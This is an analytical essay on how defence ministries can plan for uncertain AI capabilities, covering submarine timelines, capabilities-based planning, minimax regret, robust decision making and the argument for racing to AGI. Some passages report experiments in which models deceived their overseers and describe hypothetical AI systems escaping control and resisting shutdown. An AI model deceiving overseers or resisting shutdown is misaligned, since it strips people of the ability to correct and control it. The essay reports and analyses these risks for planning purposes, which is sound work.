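# Planning national defence for AI with uncertain cyber, weapons and self-improvement capabilities

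## What defence planning is and which AI capabilities it must consider

Defence planning is how a government decides what its armed forces must be able to do, what people and equipment that takes, how to pay for them and how the forces would fight. Submarines, missiles and aircraft stay in service for decades, so a ministry that buys them must guess what technology its enemies will have thirty or fifty years later. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made that harder to predict. Systems that run cyber operations on their own, help to design weapons or speed up AI research may arrive within a few years, much later or, in some cases, never. Meanwhile, governments are signing contracts for equipment that might have to face these systems.

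### The planning cycle

The stages of defence planning are broadly similar across countries, and the American version is well documented. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara introduced it in 1961, and it is now called Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), officials first review the President's National Security Strategy and the defence and military strategies beneath it, then write guidance on where the armed services should invest and what they should give up. Each service then works out the units, equipment and people it needs and puts them into a five-year funding plan, which also describes the risk in whatever it leaves underfunded. The first year of that plan becomes a budget request, which usually reaches the White House budget office in December and Congress in February. Once spending begins, officials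 compare it with results. The process typically starts more than two years before the year in which the money is spent.

Acquisition, the development and purchase of equipment, has its own management system, and as of December 2024 so did the definition of requirements. Contingency plans are also separate from the budget cycle, which determines what forces the military will have. Military commands write these plans for particular crises, such as a blockade or an attack on satellites, and must rely on existing forces.

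In March 2024, a commission created by Congress recommended that the Department of Defense replace its budget cycle with a simpler one. In the department's *Activities and Proposals in Support of Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform* (2025), officials gave the rate of technological change as a reason for reform. A faster cycle would help most with software and much less with submarines.

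### How long equipment lasts

The Columbia class is the US Navy's next class of ballistic missile submarines, which carry nuclear missiles on long hidden patrols. The Navy plans to replace its fourteen ageing Ohio-class submarines with twelve of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025). Construction of the first formally began in 2020, and the Navy originally expected delivery in 2027. By April 2024 its estimate had slipped to between October 2028 and February 2029, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. The Navy wants the submarine ready for operations in 2030.

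Since then the outlook has improved a little. Gossrow (2026), in *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery*, attributes this to shipyard work rates that more than doubled. The admiral in charge of submarine programmes still calls 2028 difficult, though achievable, according to UA.News' *Pentagon says delivery of first Columbia submarine in 2028 is achievable*. The Navy's budget documents for fiscal 2027 list March 2029, according to 19FortyFive. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, gives a date of 2031, later than any of the Navy figures cited here.

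Work on the first Columbia-class submarine began two years before the release of ChatGPT, and its delivery will come early in the programme. The Naval Submarine League's *Report to Congress on Navy's Columbia-class Submarine Program* (2025) records Navy plans to buy the last ten boats at one a year until fiscal 2035. *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the July 2026 award covers five Columbia boats and nine attack submarines. The class is due to serve until late in the century, and many of the sailors who will crew the last boat have not been born.

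Navies replace a ship's computers, sonar and software several times during its life, but its hull, reactor and reliance on staying hidden are much harder to change. Generous and colleagues point out that even modest modifications to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. They describe defence planning as resting on two clocks, one for the pace of a country's own military programmes and the other for the science and technology open to its adversaries. They claim that AI will put the clocks out of step.

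### Planning against a threat and planning for capabilities

For about four decades from McNamara's time, the Pentagon dealt with an unknowable future by planning for the most demanding enemy it could foresee. Planners wrote one or two detailed scenarios for a war against that enemy and bought the forces those scenarios called for. Davis's 2002 RAND monograph, *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, calls this a trick that served reasonably well. The Soviet Union was a threat on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so a force sized to meet it could handle most other things too. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Pentagon planned instead for simultaneous wars with Iraq and North Korea, assuming larger threats from both than seemed likely.

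The alternative is capabilities-based planning, which Davis defines as planning under uncertainty "to provide capabilities suitable for a wide range of modern-day challenges and circumstances" while working within a budget that forces choices. Capabilities-based planners also consider threats, but they don't rely on one or a very few fixed scenarios, each with a named enemy, a warning time and a list of opposing units. Davis dismisses the common contrast with "threat-based planning" as a red herring. Nobody, he writes, seriously proposes to spend nearly $400 billion a year, roughly the US defence budget at the time, on insurance against an abstract possibility that some threat might arise somewhere.

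In one of his examples, the task is to halt an invading army within 100 kilometres. An army that meets little resistance on the ground covers 40 to 100 kilometres a day, so the defender has between one and two and a half days. Command posts and reconnaissance must therefore work from the first day of the war, or something must slow the attacker until they do. This reasoning does not specify who the invader is. The requirement also leaves the means open. A force can deal with enemy air defences by destroying them, flying stealthy aircraft past them or firing from beyond their range.

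This approach applies fairly well to AI. A ministry can require its supply network to keep running through a month of intrusions that come faster than human defenders can respond, without deciding whether the intruder is a rival state, a criminal group or an AI system that nobody controls. But to budget for this, someone still has to specify how fast and how capable the intruder is, because the requirement otherwise has no upper limit, and experts disagree about both for AI.

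At the middle level of uncertainty in Tagarev and Ivanova's scheme, planners choose a set of scenarios and look for a force that copes with all of them. At the highest level, the environment may change fundamentally well within the planning horizon, for instance because a new sort of threat emerges, and scenarios drawn up beforehand may leave out the one that matters. Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, similarly thought the Pentagon's methods were vulnerable to "predictive failure".

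### The capabilities at issue

Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, so two experts who predict different dates for AGI may have different systems in mind. A defence planner can largely avoid this dispute by asking about narrower abilities, since an AI system that was useless at most office work could still matter a great deal if it were good at breaking into networks.

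In an autonomous cyber operation, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools over many steps) finds a way into a network, moves through it and steals or damages something, while people do little beyond setting the goal. As of late 2026, agents can carry out intrusions with little human direction, but it is unclear how well they would do against well-defended military networks.

AI help with chemical, biological or other weapons ranges from explaining published science to proposing untried designs. This capability also exists in part. There are early signs that AI can help with developing dangerous pathogens, but no publicly known case of AI producing a decisive new weapon. Generous and colleagues took a similar position in November 2025, when they knew of no AI breakthrough with the potential to undermine US military superiority. They added that the absence of known cases is not reassuring,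 because a state that made such a discovery would hide it. The warning is fair, but it also means that outsiders cannot treat that absence as evidence either way.

Their case for expecting more rests on cost. Some problems have answers that are easy to check, such as finding a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break some widely used codes. A team of half a dozen mathematicians at $20,000 a month each might, if very efficient, produce one promising idea a year, for a million dollars or more. AI agents can generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At that price, a state can pay for many attempts even if each is very unlikely to succeed. However, the calculation doesn't estimate the odds of success, which may be zero for some problems.

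Military AI for sensing and targeting is already in service. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System searches satellite and drone imagery and location data to find targets for artillery and other weapons, according to Task & Purpose's *The Pentagon is throwing $200 million at ‘Grok for Government’*. Drones with some ability to recognise and follow a target are also in use, though a person has usually chosen the target first. Large groups of drones that pick their own targets and coordinate an attack are still mostly in development and testing.

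Self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, with less and less human work. Parts of this process exist, but a loop that runs without people is still conjecture. Generous and colleagues cite an early example, the AI Scientist from the company Sakana AI, which generated a machine-learning paper that a workshop accepted, though that is a low bar. Self-improvement matters more to planners than its present state suggests because, if AI research accelerates, the other capabilities could arrive sooner than a plan assumes.

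Loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot reliably stop it, cuts across these categories. Generous and colleagues treat such a system as a possible new kind of adversary that deterrence might not work against. They observe that existing doctrine deals only with hostile people, whether or not a state employs them. The experiments they cite found behaviours that could contribute to loss of control, such as models deceiving their overseers, but did not find a system with the reach of a state.

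### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Planners face risk when they know the odds. If a navy has test-fired 200 missiles of one type and 10 have failed, it can estimate the failure rate at about 5 per cent and buy spares to match. Planners face uncertainty in the ordinary sense when they know the possible outcomes but have to judge the odds. For example, one analyst might see a 60 per cent chance that a host country will renew an airbase lease in two years' time, and another might see a 75 per cent chance. They agree on what will decide the renewal, and both would adjust their estimates in the same direction after news about the next election.

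Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would give them. For example, forecasters might disagree about whether AI systems will do most AI research by 2035. One extends the trend of recent years, another thinks the supply of computer chips will hold progress back, and a third doubts that present methods lead there at all. Averaging their probabilities hides the fact that they rest on different assumptions about how AI will develop. Analysts have devised decision rules for such cases that do not need a probability.

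Generous and colleagues give an example of how badly a respectable forecasting model can fail. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the hardest problems in a regular contest to predict protein shapes rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. An analyst who extended that line would have expected near-experimental accuracy in the 2070s. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, reached it in 2020. Generous and colleagues also cite an AI model that simulated weather 45,000 times faster than traditional methods. With computing speed doubling every 18 months, that speedup would have taken about 23 years through hardware improvements alone.

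These successes were picked after the fact, and a list of fields in which AI has so far changed little would look different. A protein structure is also not a weapon. A navy needs to know whether a similar leap will come in, for example, submarine detection, which Generous and colleagues name among the problems suited to AI search, but nobody has a trend line for that.

### "Super intelligence" as a label

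US government documents have used the term "super intelligence" since September 2026, but the new name does not settle which AI capabilities defence planners must consider. President Trump signed the order behind the change on 29 September, a week after telling the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order's preamble, printed with the full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, describes systems that go far beyond what the old name suggested. But section 3(a) gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in US law. That definition sets no threshold of ability, so it covers spam filters as well as frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of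 their time.

Technologists normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human intelligence overall, and no such system exists, as UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office* points out. The Pentagon's different use of the term can mislead readers of defence budgets. For example, the Navy has asked for "Super Intelligence" concepts to lay out equipment inside a future attack submarine, a design task for software, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. The same article cites Marine Corps guidance that the rules on security, purchasing and responsible use have not changed.

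The wording may yet carry legal weight. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the President's science adviser had 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress can enact. A definition would settle which systems a law covers, but testing would still be needed to find out what those systems can do.

### Where the views part

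Experts disagree about whether a government should spend money and attention now on preparing for AI capabilities whose likelihood is disputed, and if so, which preparations it should make. Some, including Generous and colleagues, argue for preparing now because defences take so long to build that any ministry waiting for agreed probabilities will start too late. Others see a contest between states in which the greatest danger is that a rival gets advanced AI first, so their first priority is to stay ahead or stop the rival from pulling ahead. Sceptics of both views would deploy the AI that already works and strengthen networks, supplies and public health against attacks of any origin, because those measures help even if the more dramatic systems never appear.

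## The case for preparing before the probabilities are known

In March 2025, Jim Mitre asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if an AI company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent. The question was hypothetical. Mitre directs research on global and emerging risks at RAND, a non-profit American research organisation. *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) argued that AGI is plausible and would have such large consequences that national security agencies should plan for it now, while experts still dispute its timing and effects.

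### Five problems without probabilities

The testimony divides the dangers into five "hard problems", drawing on a paper that Mitre wrote with his colleague Joel Predd a month earlier. One is a wonder weapon, a capability that appears suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive advantage. Mitre's example is a cyber strike so thorough that the victim cannot retaliate with a cyber strike of its own. Another is a systemic shift, which would be more gradual. Wide use of AGI could change whether hiding beats finding, whether precision beats numbers, and whether central command beats letting units act alone. Mitre reads military history as showing that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first.

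AGI might also act as a "malicious mentor" that takes people with no expertise through each step of making dangerous malware or some other weapon. Mitre grants that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, though he thinks the practical barriers are falling too. His "artificial entities" are systems that escape human control and act independently, in the extreme case resisting attempts to switch them off. His last problem is instability, because governments that race for AGI, or merely believe that a rival is close to it, could blunder into a conflict over a technology that may never work as they fear.

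Mitre attaches no probability to any of these dangers. He offers the list as a way to check whether the US National Defense Strategy has dealt with each one. The dangers need different responses. Vaccine stockpiles, for example, would help against an amateur who makes a pathogen but not against a cyber first strike.

In spoken remarks that accompany the testimony, Mitre said that officials need to keep up with a technology that companies develop outside government. Military staff need enough computing power to experiment with it, both to find uses and to look for possible routes to a wonder weapon. Mitre also said the government should have plans ready for contingencies such as loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough that takes Washington by surprise. Most of this is cheap by defence standards. A contingency plan, for example, takes staff time and a few exercises.

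Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, draw similar advice from recent history. George W. Bush planned to reduce American commitments abroad until the attacks of 11 September 2001. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions pulled him back, and Joe Biden wanted a predictable relationship with Moscow until Russia invaded Ukraine. In each case, they argue, officials could see many of the underlying trends but had mostly failed to plan for the most difficult form they might take. They conclude that leaders should be ready to change their plans whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI's progress. The examples are good evidence that surprises are common but weaker evidence for planning, because Chorev and Predd do not count the crises that officials prepared for but that never came.

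Another argument for preparing early is that being unprepared for advanced AI would do more harm than preparing unnecessarily. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, accept that AI equalling or exceeding human abilities is technically credible. They write that assuming otherwise would risk leaving the United States "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives". If the government plans for AGI and it never comes, it will have wasted some planning effort. The argument is persuasive as long as preparation takes few resources.

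Some advocates want much more than plans. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, calls for substantial government control over frontier AI development, and for treaties and the technology to verify them. He appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that a plausible catastrophe can justify action before anyone has proved that it will happen. He thinks the dangers deserve a major effort even from people who consider a catastrophe unlikely. He wrote this in late 2024, and some of the forecasts he cites are now out of date.

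The day after Mitre testified, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota report the workshop's main finding, that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures. At one extreme, progress stalls and systems in 2030 are barely better than today's. At the other, superintelligence arrives within five years. The intermediate scenarios are a plateau, continued fast progress, and an acceleration in which AI takes over much of AI research and reaches human level. Cass-Beggs and da Mota accept that people may reasonably doubt the short timelines, but they call it imprudent to be unprepared, given the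 rate of progress, the money invested and the views of credible scientists.

They assign no probabilities either. They picked scenarios that would highlight neglected dangers, and three of the five scenarios at the workshop contain superintelligence. This is a sensible way to broaden officials' thinking but a poor guide to spending, since a ministry that funded whatever helped in most of the five would be planning for superintelligence by default. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that its own method has the same problem, because when planners give every scenario equal weight, the choice of scenarios determines how much each danger counts.

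The workshop's recommendations also differ greatly in how hard they would be to carry out. Stronger cyber defences and better detection of new pathogens could fit into existing programmes. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also list a worldwide ban on developing AGI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable, which would require rival powers to agree. Uncertainty about AI can fairly easily justify measures that fit into existing programmes, but a worldwide ban needs much more argument.

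### Slow programmes and fast science

Unlike Mitre's five problems, the two-clocks image from Generous and colleagues gives a ministry a reason to act now instead of waiting for better evidence. If AI speeds up science but not weapons programmes, an adversary may find a way to defeat a submarine or a warhead faster than its owner can modify it.

Besides protein structures and weather simulation, another example comes from materials science, which matters for tank armour, stealth and hypersonic missiles. Researchers had been finding about 2,500 new stable inorganic compounds a year. An AI system then predicted nearly 400,000, which would have taken about 160 years to find at the old rate. This example is weaker than the one about proteins. AlphaFold's structures came close to what experiments measured, whereas nobody has made most of the 400,000 compounds in a laboratory, and some chemists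 dispute how many are new or useful. Stability also doesn't show whether a compound is strong enough for armour or whether a factory can produce it.

Generous and colleagues also describe how AI might speed up research in general. They cite work by Sourati and Evans on discoveries that combine ideas from different fields. Discovery slows by more than 50 per cent on average, and by more than a decade in some cases, when the researchers who know the separate ideas are several human contacts apart. An AI system that has learned from both fields' literature does not have to wait for those researchers to meet.

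Whether a ministry needs to act early depends on how long a defence takes to build and how much warning the ministry will get. Suppose a countermeasure takes ten years and clear signs of the threat appear three years before the threat itself. A ministry that waits for the signs will be exposed for seven years. If the countermeasure is a software patch that takes three weeks, the ministry can wait for the signs without being exposed. The case for acting early therefore applies to defences with long lead times, and a ministry can check which of its programmes have them.

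An adversary has slow programmes too. If one of its laboratories discovers a new way to detect submarines, it must still develop sensors, test them at sea and buy enough to cover an ocean. AI may shorten some of those steps, but the materials and protein examples concern discovery and offer little evidence about production. A threat is most likely to develop faster than the defence against it where a discovery is almost the finished weapon, as with malicious software or a method of breaking codes.

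Rapid scientific change is also a reason to avoid some large programmes, because a system a ministry orders today may be obsolete on delivery. Generous and colleagues doubt that any credible modification would protect current systems against the weaknesses AI might find, so much of what they propose is preparation to learn and respond. They want the US nuclear weapons laboratories to run AI agents on a large scale to search for possible threats, because no theory predicts what 100,000 agents on a supercomputer would discover. They also want trained teams and resources in place in case an AI system escapes control. All three authors are affiliated with one of the laboratories that would receive the money, which is a reason to have someone else check the case for it. They concede that governments have long been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never materialise.

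### A hedge that people can agree on

An invented example shows how a ministry could justify spending on preparation without an agreed forecast. An AI-enabled attack would cause an unprepared country a loss of 100 units. A limited hedge, such as backup systems and trained repair crews, costs 2 units and reduces the loss to 40. Completely rebuilding the ministry's networks costs 20 and reduces the loss to 10. The probability of the attack over the planning period is *p*.

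| Option | Cost without an attack | Cost with an attack | Expected cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 100*p* | 70 |
| Hedge | 2 | 42 | 2 + 40*p* | 12 |
| Full rebuild | 20 | 30 | 20 + 10*p* | 20 |

The expected cost of each option is its outlay plus the loss multiplied by its probability, *p*. That gives 100*p* for doing nothing, 2 + 40*p* for the hedge and 20 + 10*p* for the rebuild. The hedge has the lowest expected cost when the probability is between about 3 and 60 per cent. An analyst who puts the probability at 5 per cent expects costs of 5 from doing nothing, 4 from the hedge and 20.5 from the rebuild. For a colleague who puts it at 50 per cent, the figures are 50, 22 and 25. Both would choose the hedge, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

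The last column shows regret, which is calculated without *p*. Regret is the difference between what an option costs and what the best option would have cost in hindsight. If the attack comes, the rebuild is the best option at a cost of 30, so doing nothing has a regret of 70 and the hedge has a regret of 12. If the attack never comes, doing nothing is best, and the regret is the money spent, which is 20 for the rebuild and 2 for the hedge. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is the hedge at 12.

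The agreement has limits, because someone who puts the probability of an attack at 1 per cent would rather do nothing and someone who puts it at 80 per cent would rebuild. The example also assumes that everyone agrees how well the hedge works, and for AI that may be as uncertain as the attack. If the hedge leaves a loss of 50 instead of 40, it is still cheapest for probabilities between 4 and 45 per cent, but its largest regret rises to 22, so the minimax rule now selects the rebuild. If it leaves a loss of 90, it is cheapest only between 20 and 22.5 per cent. A ministry in this position might learn more by testing its backup systems than by commissioning another survey of AI experts.

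Adding an option can also reverse the minimax rule's ranking of two others, even if the new option is not selected and doesn't change what the others cost or prevent. Suppose a contractor offers complete protection for 21.5. The lowest possible cost after an attack falls to 21.5, which raises the hedge's largest regret to 20.5. The rebuild's largest regret is still 20, so the rule now ranks it above the hedge. The contractor's offer is not selected because its largest regret is 21.5.

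### Robust decision making

Real decisions involve more threats and options, and planners have no agreed figures for losses. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out a method for such cases called robust decision making. Its definition of deep uncertainty includes disagreement about how to value outcomes, so the method also has to work for people who want different things. It looks for a robust strategy, one that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, because a strategy that is ideal for one forecast may do badly in all the others.

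The people responsible for a decision start by dividing the problem into four elements. For example, an air force that wants to keep spare parts moving during an AI-run cyber attack lists the actions it could take, such as keeping larger stocks at each base or using a paper ordering system. It then lists uncertainties outside its control, such as how fast the intruder spreads and how many suppliers share the same software. Next it chooses measures of success, perhaps monthly flights and total cost. Finally, it models how these connect, for instance how many flights it loses for each day that parts are late.

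A computer then runs the model hundreds or thousands of times, each time testing one plan under one set of assumptions about the future. Analysts search the results for what the failures have in common. They might find that larger stocks are enough unless the intruder spreads within hours and most suppliers use the same software. This is more useful to a planner than an average over all the runs because it suggests that some suppliers could use different software. The air force adds that option, tests the new plan and weighs its cost against the failures it prevents. It repeats this until it has an acceptable plan and a description of the futures in which that plan would still fail.

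A water agency in southern California used the method to test its plan for the years to 2030. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) reports that the plan missed its cost goal in about 120 of 200 simulated futures. Costs were high when rain and snow declined by at least 10 per cent, less water soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency expected. The agency could manage any one of these alone. When the analysts added a check every five years, with corrective action if supply fell too far behind demand, the number of failures dropped to about 30. Extra recycling and storage brought it to 25. Customers who doubted climate change could still support the revised plan.

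A case closer to defence is the US Congress's decision in 2007 on whether to renew a terrorism insurance programme that compensated insurers after very large attacks. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the programme would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would give nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. Analysts at RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs and found that the results depended most on the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and on how much Congress would pay the uninsured. The programme saved money over a wide range of both. Members of Congress could therefore support renewal even if they disagreed about the likelihood of terrorism, and Congress did renew the programme. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis played a significant part in the debate, though they are judging their own work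 and Congress may have had other reasons.

In both cases, the analysts could build a model because they knew how insurance contracts pay out and roughly how rain reaches an aquifer. No comparable model connects progress in AI with losses in a war, and running a poor model ten thousand times does not make its results more reliable. Lempert and colleagues recognise that the method is most vulnerable when the set of futures is too narrow. They advise analysts to err on the side of including implausible futures and remove them later if they fail closer scrutiny, but for AI somebody still has to decide which futures are too implausible to keep.

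### Britain's risk register and the wrong pandemic

Governments more often start from a forecast. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, which underlies its public risk register, ranks threats by likelihood and impact. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks that officials judge to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in a given year. These figures come from a 2018 article and a 2021 House of Lords report, so current practice may differ.

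Without both limits, the register would fill up with speculation. At a likelihood of 1 in 100,000, the attack in the worked example has an expected cost of 0.001, and an outlay of 2 against it would be absurd. But officials can only apply a likelihood limit if they have an estimate. If one expert says 1 in a million and another says 1 in 50, officials will drop the risk or treat it as serious depending on whom they believe. The time limit is too short for defence equipment. The first Columbia-class submarine will have taken at least eight years from the start of construction to delivery, so a threat that emerges in year five would enter a two-year assessment long after the designers had finished.

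Ranking a risk first in the register does not guarantee good preparation either. Mengesha and colleagues note that pandemic influenza ranked first from 2008 to 2020, but the pandemic that then arrived was a coronavirus. British plans had not anticipated how readily people without symptoms would spread it, and a system that looks for sick people misses these carriers. Mengesha and colleagues say this made the response ineffective. That is a strong verdict, since the response had other faults and some successes. Still, the country had correctly identified a pandemic as a leading danger, then prepared for one version of it in too much detail. The Royal Academy of Engineering later reviewed the assessment's methods and recommended a wider range of scenarios, with more attention to how risks affect one another.

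The United States made a comparable mistake when it drew up 15 national planning scenarios in the 2000s, 12 of which involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this skewed the list of capabilities that officials derived from them. A defence ministry could repeat the error with AI. If it plans in detail for a rogue superintelligence that copies itself between data centres, it might be badly placed when a criminal group disables ports with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and no company can withdraw. These cases support preparing for many kinds of AI crisis rather than basing a plan on one vivid scenario, even one that advocates of preparation favour.

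### Tiny probabilities and competing disasters

One objection to preparing for many possibilities is that the list never ends. If the loss in the worked example rises from 100 to 100,000, and the hedge still costs 2 and prevents 60 per cent of the damage, the hedge is worth buying at any probability above about 1 in 30,000. If the loss is a thousand times larger again, the threshold falls to 1 in 30 million. Nobody can tell a probability of 1 in 30 million from one of 1 in 30 billion, so whoever describes the largest disaster wins the argument, and the risk of human extinction can justify almost any spending.

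Minimax regret makes this worse because it ignores probability altogether, and in the example it would lead planners to choose the hedge even at odds of one in a billion. Lempert and colleagues repeat a warning from Leonard Savage, the statistician who proposed the criterion, that it can give clearly unreasonable results when events are very unlikely and very costly. When a group uses the rule, members can also manipulate the outcome by lying about how seriously they take a possibility.

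The ministry must also divide its budget between AI and other possible disasters. If there were fifty threats like the one in the example, from solar storms to engineered pathogens, and a hedge against each cost 2, the full set would cost 100. If each threat had a 1 per cent chance of happening, the expected cost would be 50 with no hedges and 120 with all fifty. At 10 per cent, the figures would be 500 and 300. The ministry therefore needs at least a rough idea of the probabilities to decide whether the full set is worth buying.

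Advocates of preparation reply that AI's risks are far from tiny. Bengio cites a survey of nearly 3,000 published machine-learning researchers, in which between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. These are opinions about an event with no track record, and skill at machine learning does not imply skill at forecasting. The survey therefore cannot establish the probability, but it does make a figure below 1 in 100,000 hard to justify. The reply is much stronger for cyber attacks, because AI agents already carry out intrusions with little human direction. Tiny probabilities are thus a serious objection to spending on defence against a superintelligence that overthrows governments, but a weak objection to spending on backup systems for a supply network.

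Robust decision making also offers a partial answer. At the end of an analysis, officials can ask how likely the bad futures would have to be to change their decision. In the worked example, that threshold is about 3 per cent. Officials then only have to judge whether the probability is above or below the threshold, without forecasting it exactly. They can do the same for solar storms, which lets them compare AI with other claims on the budget. This does not help when the threshold is 1 in 30 million, and in that case it seems reasonable to refuse large sums until somebody can show at least part of the mechanism at work.

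The same preparation can also protect against several threats. Repair crews and paper ordering systems, for example, are useful after a solar storm as well as after a cyber attack. RAND researchers are looking for what *Planning and Preparedness* calls "no regret" investments, which would benefit a society even if a particular new risk never appears. Sceptics of AGI favour many of the same measures, so the dispute over tiny probabilities matters mostly for preparations that have no other use.

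### Hedges that provoke rivals

The example so far assumes that the ministry's choices don't affect the probability of an attack. But rivals watch each other's preparations, and some may respond by building weapons or striking sooner. Suppose the probability is 10 per cent without the hedge, so doing nothing has an expected cost of 10. With the hedge, the expected cost is 2 plus 40 times the new probability. If the hedge raises the probability above 20 per cent, its expected cost exceeds 10 and the country would be better off without it.

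The margin is narrower when an attack is less likely to begin with. If the starting probability is 5 per cent, a rise to 7.5 per cent cancels the benefit. A ministry must therefore take more care that its precautions do not make an attack more likely when the evidence for the threat is weak.

Because AI might find a way to defeat the present nuclear deterrent, Generous and colleagues suggest preparing many different means of attack, including options that the United States developed but chose not to deploy. They acknowledge that this could start a destabilising arms race. According to NSI's summary of his views, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre has also warned that progress on one of his five problems could worsen another. A secret programme to find a wonder weapon before a rival does is a likely example, because it addresses one of the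 five problems but adds to the instability that he lists as another.

The danger of alarming rivals depends heavily on what the ministry buys. Pathogen surveillance and repair crews threaten nobody. A very well protected network is more ambiguous, because a country that can withstand retaliation may feel freer to attack, and its rivals know that. Governments can reduce suspicion by explaining what a measure is for or by adopting it jointly with others. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that countries build the foundations for cooperation alongside their national preparations. RAND researchers have since put more emphasis on stability. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) treat a security order that keeps competing powers reasonably stable as a prerequisite for gaining the benefits of AI.

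Preparation may also make an attack less likely, because an enemy has less to gain from striking a country that recovers quickly. If the hedge lowers the probability from 10 to 8 per cent, its expected cost is 5.2, about half the cost of doing nothing. Nobody can measure in advance how a rival government will react, so a ministry should test each proposed hedge against both a lower and a higher probability of attack. If a hedge is worthwhile only if rivals stay calm, the ministry should compare it with cheaper measures that they have no reason to fear.

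## The case for treating advanced AI as a contest between states

Many American officials worry less about AI itself than about China getting the most advanced AI first. If advanced AI gives its first owner power over everyone else, a defence ministry that spends the decade on backup systems and repair crews has missed the main danger. Some people who accept this argument want the United States to build it first, by as wide a margin as possible. Others expect that no great power would stand by while a rival did so, and they want governments to deter the attempt, or agree on limits, before anyone makes it.

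### The argument for getting there first

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument from its proponents' writings in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. The argument assumes that very powerful AI could arrive within a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thought that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

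The next premise is that a short lead compounds. Suppose one country is three months ahead when AI systems take over most AI research, and research then runs ten times faster. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has made thirty months' worth of progress at the old rate. Aschenbrenner therefore thinks a lead of only months could be decisive. Anthropic similarly told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch, though companies raising money have an obvious reason to make such claims.

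In calendar time, however, the follower is still only three months behind, and its research also speeds up when it reaches the same point. For the lead to last, the leader must use those three months to stop the follower, or deny it something essential such as chips. Spies could wipe out the lead in a day by copying the trained model. The tenfold acceleration is also a conjecture.

Finally, the lead has to produce a military advantage. Aschenbrenner expects superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He thinks the advantage would be decisive even against a country with nuclear weapons. But these capabilities would arrive at different times, since a robot factory takes far longer to build than malicious software. A three-month lead that matters enormously in cyber operations might therefore make little difference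 in missile defence.

The winner must also be able to control what it has built. Amadori and colleagues identify this assumption as the point on which those who expect the winner to dominate disagree with those who expect superintelligence to escape its makers. If it does escape, a state gains nothing by building it first.

Someone who doubts several of these premises can still favour racing. If the United States races and AI disappoints, it has wasted money, but if it holds back and the premises are true, it may lose its independence for good. The case for a hedge uses the same comparison of regrets, but here the loss on one side is much larger. The argument holds only if racing doesn't itself make a disaster more likely.

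The best-known proposal for such a race came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel Congress created to study the relationship with China. In its annual report, the commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The government would give multiyear contracts to leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating. Unlike the original Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb inside government, this program would mostly pay private companies to work faster.

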